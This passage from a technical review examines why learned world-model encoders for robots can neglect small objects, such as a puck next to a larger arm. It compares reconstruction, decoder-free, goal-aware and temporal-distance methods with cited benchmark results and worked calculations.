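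Other tests measured how well an agent performed when its task depended on something it didn't directly control. The model did worst with a ball hanging from a cup on a string. With a background video playing in order, it also did poorly when the arm had to reach a stationary target:

| Task and background | Without reward | Attention also trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, video in order | 391 | 789 |
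| Reach a target, random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, video in order | 114 | 304 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, random frames | 98 | 303 |

The second loss explains the difference between the two reaching results. It favours anything that stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes. A stationary target fits this description, but so does a continuous video, which can displace the target. The ball moves too much to fit the description with either background. Also training the attention on the task's reward helped in all three weak cases. But ordinary DreamerV3, which rebuilds every pixel, scored 881 at reaching the target over the continuous video, so selective reconstruction had lost something there that full reconstruction kept.

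Early in a robot's practice, an encoder may capture a puck less well than the reaching target. If the puck starts every episode in the same place and the arm rarely touches it, its position doesn't help predict actions or distinguish one episode from another.

Selective attention can still preserve small objects when the robot's actions affect them. One test used a large and a small shape on changing backgrounds, with actions that changed the form and colour of both. A probe identified the small shape's form with about 99% accuracy from *StarWM*'s code but only 40% from DreamerV3's, compared with 25% for guessing. DreamerV3 did encode both shapes' positions accurately, so it had not lost the small one entirely.

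The same paper shows why the weights can't come from the reconstruction loss. When the researchers let that loss adjust the attention, the attention spread almost evenly over the image, and the return on a walking task with random backgrounds fell from 873 to 181. A pixel loss that sets its own weights tends to favour whatever covers the most pixels, which is the bias the weights were meant to correct.

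### Finding weights without a known task

Only one of these studies used a latent distance to a goal as the robot's reward:

| Study | Source of the weights or masks | What the researchers measured | Latent goal distance as reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraro and colleagues | Object masks | Object's final distance from its goal | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Masks of robot and objects | Return on rewarded tasks | No |
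| Wei and colleagues | Masks of body and objects | Image quality, motion error, policy success | No |
| Geng and colleagues | A trained controller | Errors in images and actions, safety bounds | No |
| *TaskSense* | Action prediction | Return on rewarded tasks | No |
| *StarWM* | Action prediction, optionally reward | Probes of the code, return on rewarded tasks | No |

A good return on a rewarded task shows that the policy could use the code. The policy is a trained network, so it can amplify a dimension that varies only slightly. A Euclidean distance can't do this, so a code that works well for a policy may still give a poor goal distance.

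RIG and Skew-Fit train on imagined goals before a task is specified, so there is no competent controller from which to derive pixel weights. Their only reward is the latent distance, and using it to choose the weights would reinforce whatever the distance already emphasises. Action records are available from the start, but weights based on them would favour the arm until the robot has learned to move the object, and perhaps afterwards too.

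Masks suit such systems best because they don't depend on what the robot has learned to do. Someone still has to decide which objects matter. This is easy for a table with one puck, but Kim and colleagues point out that it becomes impractical when the set of relevant objects is open-ended, like the obstacles a self-driving car might meet. A goal distance would also need to weight the arm and the objects differently, and neither of the two methods that mask them together does this.

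Mistakes in the masks can make weighting worse than using the ordinary loss. If the segmentation model misses the puck, the puck gets the background weight. With the background weight that Wei and colleagues used, the puck's variance in the example would fall from 1.5 to 0.03. At $s = 1$, the encoder would then leave out the puck, which it would have kept under the ordinary loss.

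## Third view: train the encoder without a decoder

Object masks and pixel weights change which errors count, but the encoder still learns from errors on pixels. Other researchers remove the decoder. They argue that any loss summed over pixels gives small objects a weak training signal, and that an encoder should instead learn by telling scenes apart or by predicting codes. The user also doesn't have to decide in advance which pixels matter. Most of the evidence comes from world models in the Dreamer family, which learn from a task's reward rather than from the distance to a goal image.

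### Object vanishing

In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi examined the images that Dreamer's decoder rebuilt on several simulated robot tasks. Small or thin objects that the robot needed for its task were often missing or misplaced. They call this object vanishing and take it as a sign that the latent code has lost the object.

Dreamer's scores are better evidence that the code has lost a small object than a poor reconstruction is, since a decoder can blur a puck whose position the code still contains. On a task where a two-link arm has to reach a target, Dreamer scored 947 out of 1,000 with a large target and 8 with a small one. A smaller target also requires a more precise movement, but the decoder-free method in the same paper scored 868 with the small target, so the movement was learnable.

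### Learning by telling images apart

Dreamer's training objective includes the term $\log p(x_t\,|\,z_t)$, which is high when the decoder can rebuild the image $x_t$ from the code $z_t$. Subtracting $\log p(x_t)$ doesn't affect which code is best, because that quantity doesn't depend on the code. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log p(x_t\,|\,z_t) - \log p(x_t) = \log p(z_t\,|\,x_t) - \log p(z_t).$$

The program can work with the right-hand side without drawing an image. It does need the overall probability of the code, which it estimates from the images $x'$ in the training batch. The new objective is

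$$\mathcal{J}^{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p(z_t\,|\,x_t) - \log \sum_{x'} p(z_t\,|\,x')\Big], \qquad p(z\,|\,x) \propto \exp(z^\top W e),$$

where $e$ is a list of features that a network extracts from the image and $W$ is a learned matrix. Training now amounts to a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the image that belongs to a given code. This is contrastive learning.

Hafner and colleagues had already tried this objective in the original Dreamer paper, where it did much worse than reconstruction. Okada and Taniguchi changed the test so that the model also has to look ahead:

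1. The program cuts each image of 72 by 72 pixels down to 64 by 64 at a random position. It chooses one position for the images that produce the code and another for the images that the code has to match.
2. It computes the code at some moment and predicts the code up to three steps later from the robot's recorded actions. The prediction uses a linear rule, $z_t = W_z z_{t-1} + W_a a_{t-1}$, once per step.
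3. It scores the predicted code against the image that the camera recorded at that later moment, and against all the other images in the batch.
4. Training raises the score of the correct image relative to the rest. It also keeps Dreamer's penalty on information that the world model couldn't predict.

The random crops make the matching harder, which should make the encoder learn features that matter for control. The linear rule keeps the codes of successive moments close together, whereas a more flexible predictor could predict each code from the previous one even if they were far apart. Dreaming uses the linear rule only for this part of training and still trains its policy with Dreamer's more flexible predictor.

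### How an object's size affects the contrastive loss

The arm and puck from the linear example show why this approach is attractive, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. Suppose each object is equally often in one of two places and the batch contains 101 images. A code that records only the arm's position narrows the choice to about half the batch. Adding the puck's position halves it again, which lowers the loss by just under 0.7. Adding the arm's position to a code that has only the puck's lowers the loss by the same amount.

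With a reconstruction loss at $s = 1$, recording the arm's position reduces the loss by at most 25, while recording the puck's position reduces it by at most 0.75. The contrastive loss removes this difference because it depends on how many images the code can rule out, not on how many pixels an object covers. The object only has to be large enough for the encoder to detect.

However, encoding the puck barely lowers the loss if the arm alone is enough to identify the image. Suppose the arm has 1,000 distinguishable poses instead of two. Its pose then identifies almost every image in the batch, and adding the puck's position lowers the loss by only about 0.03. With a batch of 10,000 images, many would share an arm pose and differ in the puck's position, so the reduction would again exceed 0.6. A contrastive encoder can therefore fail to encode an object of any size if something else in the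 scene already distinguishes the images.

### Dreaming against Dreamer

Okada and Taniguchi trained each method with four random seeds and recorded ten test runs for each. The table gives means and standard deviations after about 500,000 steps, or 100,000 for the ball and cup:

| Task | Dreaming | Dreamer | Dreamer with the simple contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 925 ± 48 | 698 ± 350 | 609 ± 404 |
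| Reach a small target | 868 ± 272 | 8 ± 33 | 115 ± 298 |
| Turn a spinner to a small target | 752 ± 325 | 264 ± 368 | 222 ± 379 |
| Reach a position with a UR5 arm | 845 ± 147 | 652 ± 230 | 592 ± 271 |
| Insert a millimetre-sized connector | 629 ± 391 | 169 ± 348 | 304 ± 399 |
| Reach a large target | 905 ± 210 | 947 ± 145 | 183 ± 325 |
| Turn a spinner to a large target | 661 ± 394 | 689 ± 394 | 232 ± 398 |

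Dreaming's advantage is greatest with a small target and disappears with a large one, which fits the idea that Dreamer's code was losing small targets. Dreaming also had higher averages on three tasks with thin poles, such as 811 against 432 for swinging up a pendulum. But scores varied widely between runs. With the connector, some runs probably came close to a full score while others failed outright, so four seeds leave the size of the advantage uncertain. The comparison is also from 2020 and used the first version of Dreamer, not DreamerV3.

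Removing the decoder wasn't enough to produce these gains. The simple contrastive loss did worse than reconstruction on 11 of the paper's 15 tasks. Dreaming scored 868 on the small target, but its score fell to 11, about as low as Dreamer's, when Okada and Taniguchi removed the random crops. In separate tests, it fell to 232 when they replaced the linear rule with Dreamer's predictor and to 234 when they limited prediction to one step ahead.

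The random crops may explain some of the improvement. RAD, another method in the comparison, learns a policy directly from randomly cropped images, with no world model and no separate loss for the encoder. It scored 783 ± 370 on the small target, not far below Dreaming. But it scored only 303 on the spinner and 367 on the connector, so cropping doesn't explain everything. Testing a version of Dreamer with both a decoder and random crops would have helped separate the effect of cropping from that of removing the decoder.

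Dreaming did worse than Dreamer on three of four locomotion tasks. It scored 469 against Dreamer's 955 for a two-legged walker, 566 against 781 for a running cheetah, and 78 against 172 for a one-legged hopper. In these tasks the camera follows the robot, so the robot's speed shows only in the floor moving past. Okada and Taniguchi suspect that the robot's posture was enough to tell the images apart, so the encoder could meet its training objective without recording the floor. When they fitted a decoder to the cheetah's codes afterwards, the floor's checkered pattern was missing from the decoded images.

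The encoder captured the cheetah's posture but left out the floor, even though the floor is a large part of the image. In a pushing task, an encoder could likewise capture the arm's pose but leave out the puck, especially if the robot seldom touches the puck.

### Matching features instead of pixels

Dreaming needs random crops, but cropping or shifting an image carries risks for small objects. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that random shifts can discard a small object that the task depends on. A shift can push an object near the edge out of the picture. It can also move a target three pixels wide by more than its own width. A loss that penalizes differences between the codes before and after the shift then discourages the encoder from recording the target's exact position. The arm and the target move together, so their relative position doesn't change, but the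 encoder has to extract it from very few pixels.

R2-Dreamer is based on DreamerV3 and uses neither a decoder nor altered images. At each step, the encoder turns the camera image into a list of features $e_t$. The world model combines these features with its memory of earlier steps to form the latent state $s_t$. A linear layer then maps this state to a second list, $k_t$, of the same length as $e_t$, and training makes the two lists agree.

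The program first rescales every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the $N$ images in the batch. With tildes for the rescaled values, it then computes how strongly each feature in one list correlates with each feature in the other:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde{k}_{n,i}\,\tilde{e}_{n,j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

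The first sum is zero when each feature of $k_t$ perfectly tracks its counterpart in $e_t$. The second sum penalises correlation between different features. Without it, the encoder could bring the first sum to zero by making every feature a copy of the same fact. This penalty is the "redundancy reduction" in the method's name. "BT" stands for Barlow Twins, the image-recognition method from which Morihira and colleagues took the loss. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 and computed the correlations over 1,024 images at a time.

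The rescaling reduces the effect of an object's size. Suppose one feature encodes the arm's position and another encodes the puck's. If the latent state omits the puck's position, the puck's $C_{ii}$ falls from 1 to 0 and the loss rises by 1. Omitting the arm's position also raises the loss by 1.

But this protects the puck only if the encoder already represents it. The target $e_t$ is the encoder's own output, and no term in this loss compares it with the image. The penalty on overlap encourages varied features, which may lead the encoder to represent the puck but doesn't guarantee it. Different nonlinear functions of the same arm pose can be uncorrelated, so even a large set of varied features could describe only the arm.

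### Targets a few pixels wide

To test R2-Dreamer on small objects, Morihira and colleagues took five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, and shrank the objects that matter. They call the result DMC-Subtle:

| Task | What they shrank | Size relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | The ball and the width of its string | 1/12 |
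| Swing up a pole on a cart | The width of the pole | 1/20 |
| Turn a finger to a target | The target | 1/2 |
| Move a point mass to the centre | The point mass | 1/6 |
| Reacher: reach a target with a two-link arm | The target | 1/3 |

If these sizes are widths, Reacher's target shrinks to a ninth of its original area. In the linear example, its variance would also fall to a ninth.

R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed all the methods it was compared with, including DreamerV3 and two other decoder-free agents, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2. DreamerPro trains the encoder to treat shifted copies of an image alike. TD-MPC2 plans in a learned latent space and also uses shifted images. Morihira and colleagues published the DMC-Subtle results as learning curves over five seeds, without a table of scores.

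On the ordinary versions of 20 control tasks, R2-Dreamer performed about as well on average as DreamerV3 and the other methods. The same was true on 50 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation problems, some with small objects. So the loss made a large difference only when the important objects were tiny. R2-Dreamer also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours on a walking task where the researchers' own version of DreamerV3 took 7.0.

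The most informative comparison adds random shifts to R2-Dreamer and changes nothing else. The shifts helped slightly on the 20 ordinary tasks but significantly lowered performance on DMC-Subtle, which supports the claim that shifting images can make an encoder miss small objects. By contrast, Dreaming failed on its small target without crops, and DreamerPro collapsed on the ordinary tasks without its shifts. The penalty on overlapping features seems to serve the purpose in R2-Dreamer that altered images serve in the other two.

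The comparison with DreamerV3 isolates the effect of the loss less well, because Morihira and colleagues ran DreamerV3's official code but built R2-Dreamer on their own rewritten version. They also hid parts of the Reacher image to measure which ones affected each policy. R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the target, while the other policies responded to wider areas. This test measured only the policies' responses, so another agent's encoding could still contain the target even if its policy hadn't learned to use it.

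### Tests by other groups

Morihira and colleagues suggested that their loss might also cope with moving backgrounds, but didn't test it. *StarWM* tested this, with mixed results. With a video playing continuously behind the robot, R2-Dreamer earned the highest return on most of six control tasks. In a separate test without reward, the *StarWM* researchers showed the models a geometric shape on random video backgrounds and fitted probes to their codes. R2-Dreamer lost some of the shape's features during encoding. The researchers attribute this to its loss, which gets little useful signal when the background is random. DreamerV3 encoded the shape's position almost perfectly, even though the position was random and useless for prediction.

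That second test resembles training a system like RIG, whose encoder also learns without a task reward, so R2-Dreamer's success with tiny targets may not carry over to such systems. But the shape in the test had a changing video behind it, whereas a robot's table usually stays still.

In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used the same correlation loss but trained the model to predict the next image's features instead of matching the current image's. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, clearly outperformed DreamerV3, DreamerPro and R2-Dreamer on four navigation tasks that require memory. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when they went back to matching the current image's features. On standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer performed about as well as the other agents.

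Bredis and colleagues also fitted a decoder to each agent's frozen codes to see what they contained. In the images decoded from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, objects that mattered for the task appeared in one frame and faded in later ones, while in NE-Dreamer's images they stayed. If such a decoder draws a small object in the right place, the code must contain its position. A missing object is weaker evidence that the code lacks it, because the decoder was trained on pixel errors and may have ignored a small object that the code contains. They leave open whether methods like theirs can match reconstruction when fine visual detail matters.

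*Contrastive World Models* (2026) matches the model's codes to features of small patches of future images instead of whole images. This might prevent the code from leaving out details, as Dreaming's left out the floor, because the arm's pose gives little information about whether a distant patch contains the puck. The method performed as well as reconstruction on plain backgrounds and significantly better on distracting ones. Those results concern backgrounds, so the benefit for small objects remains a conjecture.

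Some researchers keep the decoder and add a second loss, so the encoder doesn't rely entirely on a substitute for reconstruction. *Small Features Matter* gives DreamerV3 an extra loss for predicting future features, and reports faster and more stable learning. According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announced *Dreamer-CDP*, earlier decoder-free methods had consistently fallen short on hard benchmarks. Dreamer-CDP matched but did not beat reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game.

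### From task rewards to goal distances

Apart from the shape test, these studies trained their agents on a task reward, which also affects the code. Dreaming keeps Dreamer's reward-prediction loss, and R2-Dreamer's encoder also learns from predicted rewards and returns. In the reaching tasks, the reward depends on where the target is, so it can't be predicted well from a code that omits the target. The reward-prediction loss therefore pushes the encoder to keep the target, however few pixels it covers.

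The reward alone wasn't enough, because Dreamer had it too and scored 8 on the small target. An agent that never reaches the target also gets few rewards to learn from. But the reward may well have helped the decoder-free agents succeed. RIG has no comparable help, because it computes its reward from the code.

As with the weighted losses, a high return is weak evidence about distances in the code. The contrastive loss constrains distance only loosely, because it is low whenever the correct image scores well above the others, even if a puck 20 cm from its target is no farther from the goal in the code than a puck 5 cm away. Distance in the code could therefore level off as the puck moves away from its target, as raw pixel error does. Dreaming's linear rule should reduce this problem by keeping the codes of successive moments close together, but Okada and Taniguchi didn't measure distances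 to a goal.

R2-Dreamer's loss evens out the spread of individual features, but a goal distance adds up all of them. If more features describe the arm than the puck, the arm still dominates the distance, as it did in the linear example when it took up nine dimensions. The loss rescales $k_t$ and $e_t$ only while computing their correlations and doesn't constrain the scale of the latent state $s_t$, so distances between latent states could be even more lopsided.

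A practical obstacle is that the latent state in all the Dreamer-style agents includes a memory of earlier images and actions, while a goal image has no history. A program would have to compare the encoder's features for single images or invent a history for the goal.

Whether a decoder helps may also depend on what the code is used for. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained a robot policy inside a world model on long manipulation tasks, with and without image reconstruction. The policy improved more with reconstruction. The paper notes that planning had worked better without reconstruction in LeWorldModel, another recent system, and suggests that planning benefits from a compact code while a policy needs more detail about the objects. RIG and Skew-Fit use the same code for the policy's input and for the reward, so removing their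 decoder could improve one and harm the other.

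## Fourth view: keep the whole-scene code and change the goal or the distance

Masking, pixel weighting and decoder-free training all change what the encoder learns. Supporters of the fourth view prefer to keep one code for the whole scene. They blame how people specify the robot's goals, or how the program measures distance between codes.

### The case for coding everything

When a robot practises before anyone has given it a task, its designers can't know which objects will matter. If they mask or weight pixels, they have to guess, and masks made for a puck have to be replaced when the next task is to close a drawer. A whole-scene code doesn't require that choice, so one code can serve any number of tasks, including those in which the arm's own pose is the goal. A goal image also specifies that pose, so a robot that matches the arm but doesn't move the puck has done part of what the image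 shows.

People who supply a goal image rarely want every detail matched, though. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a general-purpose manipulation agent, points out that goal images contain a lot of information unrelated to the desired behaviour, such as the lighting or the positions of irrelevant objects. RoboCat learned by copying demonstrations, so it didn't have to measure the distance to a goal, but a system that does needs some way to weight each difference.

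Research on navigation shows that a code can contain the information needed for planning even when distance in that code is a poor objective. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), an agent had to plan its way between two rooms joined by a door. With squared latent distance as the objective, it reached 26% of distant goals. A probe could read the agent's position from the code almost perfectly, and planning with the distance between positions read out this way reached 88%. A network that estimated the number of steps to the goal did best, at 98%. For the same distance in space, its estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay in between, whereas squared latent distance was 4% lower. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) also replaces the planner's Euclidean distance with a learned temporal distance and leaves the encoder and predictor unchanged.

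The navigation task had no object to push, so it can't show whether a temporal distance would also correct the imbalance between an arm and a puck.

### Counting steps instead of comparing codes

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, tried this on robots that move objects. Their system, LEXA, is based on Dreamer and trains its world model by reconstructing images. It has two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer seeks unfamiliar situations and is rewarded where several small networks disagree in their predictions of the next latent state. The achiever is trained to reach images that the robot has already collected. Both policies learn on sequences imagined by the world model, then act in the real environment to gather more images. A user can then supply a goal image, and the achiever tries to reach it without further training.

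In one version of LEXA, the achiever's reward is the cosine similarity between the current latent state and a state inferred from the goal image. Mendonca and colleagues report that this reward produces policies that ignore objects. Matching the whole image requires matching both the robot and the objects, but the robot's position is much easier to control, so the policy concentrates on it.

The other version uses a temporal distance, which a network $d_\omega$ learns as follows:

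1. The world model imagines the achiever acting for up to $H$ steps.
2. The program picks two moments from this sequence, $k$ steps apart. From each latent state, it predicts the features $\hat e$ that the encoder would produce for the image at that moment.
3. Training adjusts the network so that
$$d_\omega(\hat e_t, \hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H}.$$
4. For a tenth of the training pairs, the second image comes from a different sequence, and the program labels the pair with the maximum distance.

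The reward is $-d_\omega(\hat e_t, e_g)$, where $e_g$ contains the encoder's features for the goal image. The goal image has no history, and comparing features of single images doesn't require one.

An arm can cross the table in a few steps, so even a large difference in its pose adds little to the temporal distance. Suppose the hand is 6 steps from the puck, pushing the puck to its target takes 10 steps, and moving from there to the pictured pose takes another 8, so the goal is 24 steps away. If the hand instead goes straight to its pictured pose, 12 steps from the puck, it still has to go back, push the puck and return, so the goal is then 30 steps away. This move increases the temporal distance by a quarter, whereas in the linear example with $s = 1$ it halved the latent distance.

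This calculation uses the true minimum number of steps, but the network learns from what the achiever does. If the achiever never touches the puck, two moments from the same sequence differ only in the arm's pose, so the network learns arm travel times. The pairs from different sequences partly make up for this. If the puck's position varies between sequences, they teach the network that a misplaced puck is far from the goal, but not that a puck 2 cm from its target is better than one 20 cm away, because both get the maximum distance. LEXA learned more slowly without these pairs. Mendonca and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the true minimum as the achiever improves.

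### Where each distance did better

They tested both versions on goal images from four simulated environments, with three random seeds. The table gives the average success rates:

| Environment | What the goal images require | Temporal distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Moving one or two household objects | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Two bins | Reaching, or moving one or two blocks | 69.4% | 45.8% |
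| Four-legged robot | Taking up a body pose | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Two-legged walker | Taking up a body pose | 36.7% | 73.1% |

The arm's position did not count toward the scores for moving objects. A block had to finish within 10 cm of its target, and in the kitchen the robot also had to avoid disturbing the other objects. Hand placement counted only for the reaching goals in the bins environment.

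In that environment, cosine distance worked on the simple goals, and most of the gap came from the three tasks with two blocks. The gap was larger in the kitchen. With the temporal distance, LEXA made progress on four of the six single-object tasks, including the small light switch, and solved some goal images that required moving the kettle and opening a cabinet. With cosine distance, it made very little progress.

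Cosine distance did much better than the temporal distance on body poses, where the robot is the only thing that has to move. It gives a useful reward from the start, while the temporal distance has to be learned from scratch. Even after training, the temporal distance may be at a disadvantage. If the robot can correct a wrong joint angle in a step or two, the error barely affects the distance but still counts against success.

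Choosing a distance therefore requires knowing whether the goals will mostly concern the robot's body or the objects around it, which is part of the decision that a whole-scene code was supposed to avoid. Later papers also differ on which distance suits which task. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) plans with a learned temporal distance when an agent moves between rooms or an arm reaches for a target, but uses plain latent distance for pushing a block and moving a cube.

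One result does support the claim that a single code can serve many tasks. Mendonca and colleagues trained one agent across the different environments. It made progress on kitchen tasks, on both reaching and moving blocks in the bins, and on the walker's poses when it used the temporal distance, but it made no progress in the kitchen when it used cosine distance.

A temporal distance helps little if the robot rarely moves anything. The researchers also tested dynamical distance learning, an older method that learns a similar distance but has no separate explorer, and gave it the same kind of world model. It succeeded on 35.4% of the goals in the bins environment, fewer than LEXA with cosine distance, and on none in the kitchen. On Skew-Fit's pushing task, LEXA left the puck 2.3 cm from its goal on average, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm for RIG. It is hard to tell how much of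 this improvement comes from LEXA's distance, because its explorer and world model also differ from those methods.

The comparison between LEXA's two versions is much cleaner, although their encoders' training data differed. Half of each agent's real-world data came from its achiever, so the agent that learned to move objects also trained its encoder on more images of moved objects. Ferraro and colleagues later showed that a separate object code could improve results further.

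### Reconstructing the difference from the goal

Another approach keeps the decoder but has it rebuild only what differs from the goal. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, start from the observation that a planner doesn't need equally good predictions for every possible action. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$, $\hat c_i$ its predicted cost, and $c_1$ the cost of the best plan. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will end up within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan if

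$$|c_1-\hat c_1| < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |c_i-\hat c_i| < (c_i-c_1)-\varepsilon$$

for every plan whose true cost exceeds $c_1+\varepsilon$. The worse a plan is, the larger the error the planner can tolerate. An ordinary reconstruction loss ignores this and spends effort on predicting scenes that have nothing to do with the goal.

Their encoder therefore receives the current image $x_t$ and the goal image $x_g$ together, and the decoder has to reconstruct $x_g - x_t$. Anything that looks the same in both images disappears from this difference. A second network predicts how the joint code will change under given actions. The planner compares the predicted codes with the code for a finished task, obtained by giving the encoder the goal image twice. For training, the researchers recorded 100,000 images of a robot acting at random, cut them into clips of 30 steps, and treated the last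 image of each clip as its goal.

The difference image leaves out static backgrounds and untouched objects, but it still contains the arm whenever the arm's pose differs from the goal. In the linear example, if the puck changes places between the current image and the goal in a fraction $q$ of the training pairs, its variance in the difference image is $4q\lambda$, or $6q$. At $q = 0.5$ this is 3, so the code keeps the puck even at $s = 2$, where an ordinary code loses it. At $q = 0.1$ it is 0.6, and the code loses the puck even at $s = 1$. A robot acting at random moves its arm in nearly every clip but may seldom hit the puck, so reconstructing the difference could increase the arm's advantage over the puck.

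The researchers compared the method with a standard latent model, a model trained to predict actions, and RIG on four simulated tasks: pushing one block, pushing two, closing a door and opening it. Success depended on the blocks or the door, not on the arm. The method had the highest success rate on all four tasks, by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of them. Averaged over 1,000 random action sequences, its prediction errors were no smaller than those of the other models, but on the ten best sequences they were by far the smallest. When a poor plan made the arm hit blocks that were irrelevant to the goal, the method's model didn't predict their movement at all.

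Giving the encoder the goal image may matter more than rebuilding the difference. Both helped on every simulated task except closing the door. But on recordings from real robots, a version that received the goal and rebuilt the full image predicted about as well as one that rebuilt the difference. In one of those recordings, a standard video model did not capture the motion of a small spoon moved by the arm, while the goal-aware model did. These tests can't show whether the gains come from better prediction or a better distance, because the new code changes both.

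Nair, Savarese and Finn expect the method to struggle with moving distractors and changing light, which make the current image differ from the goal in irrelevant ways. Someone would then have to tell the system which differences matter.

### Goal images in which only the object changes

The user can also take the arm out of the comparison by photographing the goal with the arm in its starting pose. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used such goal images to test a family of world models. Their features come from a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, as in Slot-JEPA, and the models learn to predict how actions will change those features, not to reconstruct pixels. The planner searches for actions whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal image.

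When the arm's starting pose matches its pose in the goal, the arm adds nothing to the initial distance, so the robot can't earn an easy reward by aligning it. But the robot has to leave that pose to push anything. In the linear example at $s = 1$, the misplaced puck gives a squared distance of 1.33 at the start. Moving the arm away raises it to 5.25, and it falls to zero only once the puck is in place and the arm is back. A planner that looks one step ahead would therefore keep the arm still from the start, whereas in the usual failure the robot first moves the arm to match the goal pose and then stops.

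Zholus and colleagues call such tasks non-greedy, because the robot has to temporarily lose progress towards the goal. In their simulated pushing task, the arm had to come down to a bag of flour, push it 10 to 15 cm and rise back to its starting pose. The planner looked five steps ahead. They trained models of different sizes, and all of them began to succeed only once training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. The test was lenient, as it only required the bag to move towards its target.

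Every model used the same encoder and the same distance, so neither can explain why the smaller models failed. The larger models predicted the effects of actions better. Using a goal image with a matching pose therefore depends on good predictions several steps ahead, which a method like RIG doesn't make.

The researchers also used matching poses on a physical arm. They made each goal image by running a fixed motion and placing the object by hand. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting it and 27% at moving it to a new place. They didn't repeat the tasks with the arm elsewhere in the goal image, so the results don't show how much the matching pose helped.

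### A target for the object alone

A user who doesn't care where the arm ends up could give the robot a target position for the object instead of a goal image. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, did this with world models that receive simulated laser scans. Their models don't reconstruct their input either. In a task with an arm and a cube, the goal is only the cube's target position $c$.

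The planner still needs a code to compare with, and a code describes the whole scene. A separate network $m$ therefore builds one from the target and the current code $z_t$. It learns from pairs of moments in the same recording by minimising

$$\lVert m(c_{t+k}, z_t) - z_{t+k}\rVert^2,$$

where $c_{t+k}$ is the cube's position $k$ steps later and $z_{t+k}$ is the code at that time.

The target doesn't determine the arm's pose, so the network has to guess it. The guess that minimizes squared error is the average of the plausible codes. In the linear example, where the arm has two places, the average lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from the goal and only the puck affects which plan is better. With a continuous range of poses, the average would instead favor plans that move the arm towards the middle of that range. The current code narrows the range to poses the arm could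 reach within a few steps.

For one of their models, leaving out the current code lowered the success rate on the cube task from 82.4% to 72.0%. Random actions succeeded 46% of the time, so this model lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance. Three other combinations of model and goal network lost between 0.8 and 7.2 points. On three other tasks, where the target determined the position of everything that could move, the current code made little difference.

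Planning with a full scan of the goal, arm included, succeeded 84.2% of the time with the same model. Leaving the arm's pose unspecified therefore saved the user from producing a scan but didn't make the robot more successful. It also required the cube's true position at every moment of the training recordings. These labels specify in advance which object matters, and a new kind of object would need new ones.

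### A distance can't restore what the code leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a temporal distance only has access to the codes, so it can't respond to a puck that the encoder has left out. With a squared-error loss, the best estimate the network can then make is

$$d^*(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}[\,k \mid z, z_g\,],$$

the average number of steps over all the places where the puck might be. This average can vary only with the rest of the scene, which on a bare table means the arm. Counting steps would then reproduce the failure it was meant to prevent.

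LEXA can have this problem because its world model learns from reconstruction, and the program computes the current image's features from the resulting latent state. LEXA succeeded with blocks, so the state contained at least some information about them. In the kitchen, where Mendonca and colleagues note that the objects are less clearly visible than the blocks, LEXA made no progress on two of the six single-object tasks. The latent state may have lost those objects, or the robot may never have learned to handle them.

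Supporters could answer by also training the encoder on temporal distance, so that the code has to keep whatever determines the number of steps. In *Progress-JEPA*, this kind of training improved success on the cube task by 14.2 percentage points over an earlier world model, even though both models planned with plain latent distance. But this changes the encoder's training, which supporters of the fourth view had hoped to avoid.

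Keeping the object in the code isn't always enough either. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* reports tests in which a learned temporal distance still gave more weight to the arm than to the object, and aiming for nearby targets taken from recorded routes worked far better.

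## Is the object missing from the code or outweighed in the distance?

The four views call for different remedies partly because they assume different faults. If the latent code has lost the object, the encoder's training has to change. If the code contains the object but the arm outweighs it in the distance, a new encoder alone may not help, because the arm can still outweigh the object in the new code. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the code and the distance.

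### Two measurements that separate the faults

A linear probe tests whether the object is in the code. Researchers freeze the encoder, collect images in which they know the object's position $p$, and fit a linear formula $\hat p = Wz + b$ that estimates the position from the code $z$. They then score the formula on new images, often with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p-\hat p)^2}{\sum (p-\bar p)^2},$$

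where $\bar p$ is the average position. A score of 1 means perfect estimates, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that guess.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the object is missing, because the code may contain its position in a form that a linear formula can't read. *LeWorldModel* (2026) therefore also uses a small neural network as a probe. For one of the models it tests, the linear probe's estimates of a robot's joint velocity had a correlation of about 0.12 with the true values, compared with 0.54 for the network's estimates.

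The arm-to-object cost ratio tests whether the object counts. Starting from a scene that matches the goal image, researchers displace only the arm and measure the distance to the goal, then displace only the object and measure it again:

$$\kappa = \frac{d(\text{only the arm displaced})}{d(\text{only the object displaced})}.$$

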